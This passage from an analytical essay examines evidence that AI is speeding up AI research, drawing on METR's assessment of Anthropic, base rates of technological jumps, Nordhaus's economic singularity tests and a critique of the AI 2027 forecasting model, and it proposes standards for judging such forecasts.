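AI progress also speeds up less than researchers do. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from more computing power and data. For example, if algorithms account for 70% of progress and improve 25% faster, progress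 speeds up by about 17%.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The fullest attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

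The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

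A doubled pace alone does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. AI did little AI research then. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the newer acceleration is in addition to that one.

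In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several explanations for a jump in the scores of Anthropic's models earlier in 2026. The company might have been catching up with its rivals. It might have used unusually large amounts of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. Its models might have learned general skills that help on many tests at once. Or AI might have made its researchers much more productive, though Todd doubted this.

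Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's later work made it confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors played a larger part in the acceleration of late 2025.

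Readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. The guess therefore deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, but less than a published measurement.

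Small differences in these estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is crossed when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation. In an August document, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. None of the measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that July's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment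 and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has also crossed the doubling threshold.

### Better algorithms and more chips

The effect of faster research on AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from research and how much from larger computers. Outsiders have had to estimate this without knowing how much computing power companies use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a company could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computation.

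On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Public estimates of these amounts have typically been too high, so outsiders who rely on them credit larger computers with gains that came from better methods.

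Kaplan's account strengthens one step in the case for an explosion. If better methods drive most progress, AI that speeds up the search for them can speed up progress without waiting for new chip factories. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if better algorithms account for most of the improvement in models, the supply of chips for experiments could determine how fast researchers find those algorithms.

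He also published a record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to solve problems and assist users. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's record the month before. The loss falls over time at both companies, but it does not reflect what the models gain from later reinforcement learning, which was the main new element of the acceleration in 2024.

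### Whether the speed-up compounds

A single doubling of the pace of progress looks the same at first as the start of a series of doublings. The table shows total progress, measured in years at the old pace, if the pace doubles only once and if it doubles at the start of every year.

| Years since the first doubling | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
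| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |

METR's data span about one year of faster progress, so they cover only the first row. A steady pace of 1.9 and a pace that climbed from 1.4 to 2.4 would have the same average over that year, and the margin of error is too wide to tell which occurred.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is relevant evidence because several skeptics predicted such obstacles. But he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and an obstacle might not appear until AI does more of the work. The people in METR's survey expected the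 gain to keep growing, but more slowly. Looking back, they put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times the unaided level in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-improving agents, gives a stricter test of compounding. It distinguishes an AI system from its "improver", the procedure that proposes changes to the system, evaluates them and keeps the good ones. A fixed improver can produce better and better systems without getting better at improving them. Under the paper's definition, recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too. One way to check would be to give successive improvers the same starting system and resources, and see whether the later ones improve it more.

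Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Both started from the same code, so the newer model was better at improving it. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

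This is the best public evidence for the kind of self-amplifying ability Chalmers described, but it covers only one small task with a fixed goal. It also doesn't show how much Opus 4 contributed to building Mythos Preview. If people did most of that work, the rise from 3 to 52 mainly reflects their progress.

### The case that self-improvement levels off

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence already counts against the hypothesis. He writes that every experiment designed to test it has produced "modest gains over one or two cycles followed by rapid plateauing", but he cites no such experiment. He also says that the gains of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models level off after two to four extra reasoning steps. A model doesn't change itself by reasoning longer about a question, so a plateau there would be weak evidence about self-improvement. OpenAI's announcement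 of o1 also reported that accuracy kept rising with more time to think.

El Louadi's two charts are no stronger. He calculated the line in the first from the growth of training compute and a standard formula that links compute to a model's error, not from measured results. The line shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, without the upward bend that an explosion would bring, but it would have stayed smooth however much AI had sped up research.

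The second chart compares spending on AI research with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%. METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit, rose quickly over the same years.

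El Louadi was right that no AI system had improved itself over many rounds without people setting the goals and rules, and the experiments published in 2026 have not changed that. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people picked the faults and the tests, and the agents never modified themselves.

Liu and colleagues offer better support for a plateau. They cite studies in which models failed to improve their answers, or made them worse, when revising without outside help, but revised better when given reliable information about their errors. They also warn that successive changes to an agent can interfere with one another and undo earlier gains. This evidence suggests that self-improvement stalls when feedback is poor, which fits the contrast between the agents' success with public tests and the models' weak results on TASTE.

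### Testing whether chips are the limit

Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and the two contradicted each other. More records of the same kind are unlikely to show which is right, because companies hired people and bought chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI proposed experiments to test whether computing power is the limit.

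A suitable experiment would vary the number of researchers and the number of chips independently. Four groups would work on the same problem, such as training a model to a given standard with as little computation as possible. One would have the usual number of researchers and chips, another ten times the researchers, a third ten times the chips, and the last ten times both. If extra researchers achieved little without extra chips, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would be unlikely. If the group with only extra researchers achieved nearly as much as the group with ten times both, chips would not be much of a limit.

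Such a test is much easier to run with AI agents than with people, because an experimenter can start ten times as many agents in minutes. Chen and colleagues already had the equipment, but they gave every method the same half hour on one chip, so their results can't show what more chips would have added. A test on small models might also mislead, since the best methods for small models are not always the best for large ones.

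Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines this last difficulty with an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times as large 4 times as efficient. Someone who compares old and new methods only at the larger size would credit researchers with a fourfold gain, though most of it appeared because computing power grew. With a fixed stock of chips, gains of that kind would stop. Davidson thinks the effect is small because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. He does not have the companies' figures, and in late November 2026 he was still asking them to publish the data that would settle the question.

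Some of the missing figures have begun to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, and it includes first measurements of all three. The figures on computing power could help replace the fixed ratio of experiments to training that Whitfill and Wu had to assume, but so far they cover only one company in one year.

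## Standards for a forecast of sudden technological change

AI companies are publishing more figures, but people can still draw opposite conclusions from the same ones, as Kurzweil and Modis did from the history of technology. Readers need a way to judge a forecast before its date arrives. Research on forecasting and the dispute over this hypothesis suggest six things to ask for.

### What to ask of a forecaster

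To be testable, a forecast needs a measurable quantity and a date. The quantity also has to be connected to the event people care about. According to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a trend line that has been steady for years often stays steady for another year or two, but it is much harder to tell what height of the line corresponds to an important change in the world. A forecaster may predict a test score exactly and still be wrong about what machines with that score can do.

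The forecaster should also write down the model used to derive the date from the data, and show what rival curves would predict from the same data. Readers can then see which assumption produces the answer. If they see only one curve, they may think the data led to a conclusion that came from the choice of curve.

A range of dates shows uncertainty better than a single date, but a bad model can produce a range too. The forecaster should change the inputs one at a time and report how far the forecast dates move. If a small change in a guess moves the dates by decades, the forecast is little more than that guess. Something is also wrong if a huge change in an important measurement hardly moves the dates, because the forecast is then barely using that measurement.

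A base rate, meaning how often something similar has happened before, gives a starting point that does not depend on how vividly anyone can imagine the event. Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which past cases were similar. Their disagreement is a reason to report several base rates and explain any departure from them.

A forecast for 2045 is of little use today if nobody can check any part of it before then. The forecaster should say which earlier events would count in its favor and, more importantly, which would count against it, because people who look only for confirming signs usually find some.

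Forecasters should also publish probabilities where anyone can score them. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 score 0.95 on that question, and the AI experts who gave 8.6% score 0.84. One question shows little about a forecaster's skill, which is better measured by an average over dozens of questions.

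### What it is unfair to ask

No intelligence explosion has happened yet, so forecasters have no past rate to work from, but that does not make one unlikely. Before December 1942, nobody had started a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as they stacked layers of graphite and uranium, and calculated from the counts which layer would be enough to start one. They based this forecast on measurements of the parts of the process. Critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can fairly ask for similar measurements, such as the returns to research effort.

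It is unfair to ask a forecaster for an exact date, since someone could have good evidence that a process will accelerate without knowing when. A forecaster also can't describe what machines more capable than any person would invent, and I. J. Good's argument was no weaker because he did not try. It is also unfair for advocates to ask critics to prove that an explosion is impossible, since it is enough for a critic to give a low probability and good reasons for it.

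### How often technologies jump

The most extensive attempt at a base rate for sudden progress is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It looked for discontinuities, or jumps in a measured trend, and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

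The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, in 20 of the trends, and 39 of these jumps were of more than a century. But many trends were so irregular or poorly recorded that a jump was hardly surprising. When the researchers kept only clear departures from an established trend, which they judged by eye, 14 jumps of more than a century remained, in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

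Ten events produced those 14 jumps. The table gives five of them, with details from Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure, from about 13 to 62.5 meters | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 |
| The *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship, to about five times the previous weight | About 400 |
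| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight, from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | About 7,000 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor, from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, without following a formal selection procedure. They expected the sample to be heavily skewed toward large jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 3% over thirty years.

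Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. The Toronto network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years of data.

This base rate has limited relevance to an intelligence explosion, because capability could accelerate enormously along a smooth curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes this kind of fast but continuous takeoff from a discontinuous one. The study also measures jumps in years of progress, and a jump large enough to count is nearly impossible in a fast-moving field. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. A new model that could suddenly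 do tasks a thousand times as long as its predecessor's would be less than six years ahead of the trend, which is below the study's ten-year threshold.

Changes in the rate of progress are closer to what an explosion would involve. Grace counted relatively sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For instance, the maximum intensity of artificial light rose by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Grace calls these counts a quick observation that needs checking, and the skewed sample affects them too.

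The study also includes a trend that implied a singularity, which never happened. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had followed a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship, about a decade before that date. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

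The ship was about 400 years ahead of its time if earlier ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically. The number of jumps in history therefore depends partly on which curve the researchers treat as normal, so even estimating a base rate requires comparing rival curves.

### Multiplying the steps

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually depend on several claims all being true. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. People tend to find a story's ending likely when each step sounds likely, and multiplying the probabilities corrects for this.

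Multiplying five 80% chances to get 33% is valid only if the claims are independent, or if each 80% is the chance of that step given all the earlier ones. Claims about AI are often true or false together. For example, there might be a 70% chance that current methods are sufficient. If each step has a 95% chance when they are and a 45% chance when they aren't, and the steps are otherwise independent, each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 55%. If a single fact decided every step, the chance of all five would be 80%. Dependence can also lower the result. If exactly one of the five claims must be false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has an 80% chance of being true but the chance of all five is zero.

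An intelligence explosion could happen even if the chain fails. For example, better software and better hardware might cause one together even if neither could alone. If the chance of an explosion when the chain fails is one in four, the total probability is 33% plus a quarter of the remaining 67%, or about 50%.

Critics can make any forecast look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, since multiplying ten probabilities of 80% gives only about 11%. The split is fair only if the conclusion needs every step and each step's probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps have occurred.

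A story that specifies what happens each month is also less likely to come true than its outline. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland broadly agreed that many of the concrete events in a scenario he co-wrote are unlikely, as the concrete events of any real future would be. He said his team had tried to get the most important points right. Readers should therefore judge such a scenario by its main claims, provided the forecasters identify those in advance.

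### Nordhaus's tests

Economists have tried to make a version of the hypothesis testable with ordinary statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, and asks what the US economy would look like as growth approached that rate.

Nordhaus starts from the point that production needs labor, energy and materials as well as information. If companies can easily replace these other inputs with information technology, so that the elasticity of substitution is above 1, information technology makes up a growing share of production and growth speeds up. If they can't, the scarce inputs limit production, and cheaper computing eventually stops raising growth. In a simulation with a fixed labor force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.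 Wages soar too, although nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

He derived six tests from this reasoning and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
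| Capital receives a growing share of income | Its share rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | It did, but slowly | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Productivity surges in other industries, if official figures are missing gains in information technology | No broad surge | Negative |

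Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, using tests that anyone can repeat and saying in advance which results would favor the hypothesis. His dates are weaker because they assume a straight-line trend, while the hypothesis he was testing predicts acceleration. In his simulation, rapid growth becomes obvious once capital receives about 80% of income, and he extended the recent trend to reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. He called such projections primitive. He also gave no probability, so a participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* had to guess that he would put the chance of a singularity before 2100 at no more than about 10%.

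His model also leaves out Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in the simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. The negative results are therefore evidence that information technology had not begun to take over the economy by 2015, but little evidence about whether AI research could accelerate inside a few companies before affecting the rest of the economy.

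More recently, output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the late 1940s and shows no sign of a surge, though Nordhaus used a broader measure of productivity that also counts capital.

Labor's share of income has moved more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that it was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, then a record low. The bureau later put it at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Using a measure that excludes the earnings of the self-employed, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national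 income.

If labor receives 52.8%, capital receives 47.2%. Capital would reach 80% around 2096 at Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year, or around 2043 at the first-half 2026 pace of two points a year. The choice of which years to extend moves the date by half a century, so the date deserves much less weight than the direction of change. Two quarters are also far too short to establish a trend, revisions may change the figures, and labor's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

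### The model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a statistical forecast and the code behind it, which few earlier scenarios had offered. The main forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", which is roughly an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

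The simpler of their two methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, but with an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Each gave about 40% weight to exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The method then shortened the projected time further to account for AI's help with research, and repeated the calculation many times with different random inputs to produce a range of dates.

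Two months later, a physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the accelerating curve's shrinking doubling times add up to the first doubling time divided by 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, however long it was in 2025. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, not allowing for AI's help.

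| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that started with a horizon 60 billion times shorter would arrive only eight months later. The date depends mostly on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters allowed for uncertainty in the first doubling time but fixed the 10%, with little explanation. At 5% the curve would end after 90 months, and at 20% after 22.5 months. A graph on the website used 15%, which would give 30 months.

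As titotal acknowledges, a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it becomes absurd later. The program also stopped using the curve once AI reached the required horizon. The full model was more sensitive to the starting horizon than the curve was. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035.

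titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He also ran the forecasters' formula for AI's help with research backward, which implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3% to 30%. A model that disagrees with its maker's own estimate of recent progress needs to be fixed before anyone uses it to predict the future.

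The forecasters preferred their second, more complicated method, which began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They fitted an S-curve to AI scores to find when AI would match the best human, whose score they put at 1.5. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that any ceiling from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar results. But that range includes only ceilings above the human score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never match the best human, so the forecast depends on the assumed ceiling.

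titotal then found that the simulation did not use the S-curve at all. Each forecaster had supplied a range of dates directly. He first wrote that the write-up had left this input out, then corrected himself because one of its tables did include it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied to titotal's critique on the day it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. They acknowledged several mistakes, promised corrections and offered titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and challenged critics to build a better model. They first wrote that the critique would not move their median date much, but later added that the changes it prompted might. Lifland had already released a version of the model that treated the 10% as uncertain and made other changes, which delayed his median by about two years, to 2030.

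In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz valued the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That is fair for the series of 11 measurements, since any smooth curve will miss some of them. But it does not answer titotal's objection to the fixed 10%, which was that a guess determined the date.

titotal also concluded that people should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on such forecasts. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts his technical criticism but considers him overconfident on this point. Some plans do work across many futures, and the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* helps officials look for them by describing five scenarios in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. But officials with a limited budget still have to decide how much to spend on each possibility,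 and for that they need at least rough probabilities.

The group published a new model in December 2025. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The definition is clear, but no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so observers may disagree about when the milestone has been reached.

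According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and said it had become somewhat more confident.

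The revisions have gone in both directions, which is a good sign. If they always went the same way, the forecasters could have predicted the next revision and made it already. But a shift of about 18 months in one quarter shows that any single date deserves little confidence. One of the forecasters wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that another year of data should, on average, narrow the range, "or else we're messing something up", but that evidence for later dates could widen it by spreading the possibilities over more years.

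*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) also considers a method that extrapolates revenue instead of time horizons. It puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about this, since every earlier technology industry that grew so fast eventually leveled off, but they give the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work. The forecast is at least easy to check, because revenue would have to keep quadrupling each year.

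### Four forecasts compared

The table applies the six demands to forecasts by Kurzweil, by Modis, and by Muehlhauser and Salamon, and to the statistical forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Modis's forecasts met most of the demands and were still wrong, but readers could discover his mistakes within a few years. Muehlhauser and Salamon were more careful about what they did not know, but they left much less for anyone to check. The *AI 2027* forecasters published their code, which allowed an outsider to find its faults in two months.

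| Demand | Kurzweil | Modis | Muehlhauser and Salamon | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity and date | Yes for computing per dollar; no measure for the singularity itself | Yes, for several trends | A century, but no measure | Yes, though the milestone requires judgment |
| Explicit model and rival curves | A growth law, with little attention to rivals | Yes, S-curves against exponentials | A simple model of AI's arrival, none of the explosion | Yes, but with weak reasons for the accelerating curve |
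| Uncertainty and changes of input | Little | Some error margins; ceilings depended on the data chosen | Wide uncertainty, with few figures | Wide ranges, but a decisive input was fixed |
| Base rate | Five methods of computing | Past S-curves | 56 years without human-level AI | Mainly the recent growth of time horizons |
| Early signs | Yes, the price of computing | Yes, slowing growth | Factors that could speed or slow progress, without thresholds | Yes, time horizons and dated events |
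| Public record | Yes, but he scores himself generously | Yes, with many failures | Almost nothing to score | Yes, with published corrections and revisions |
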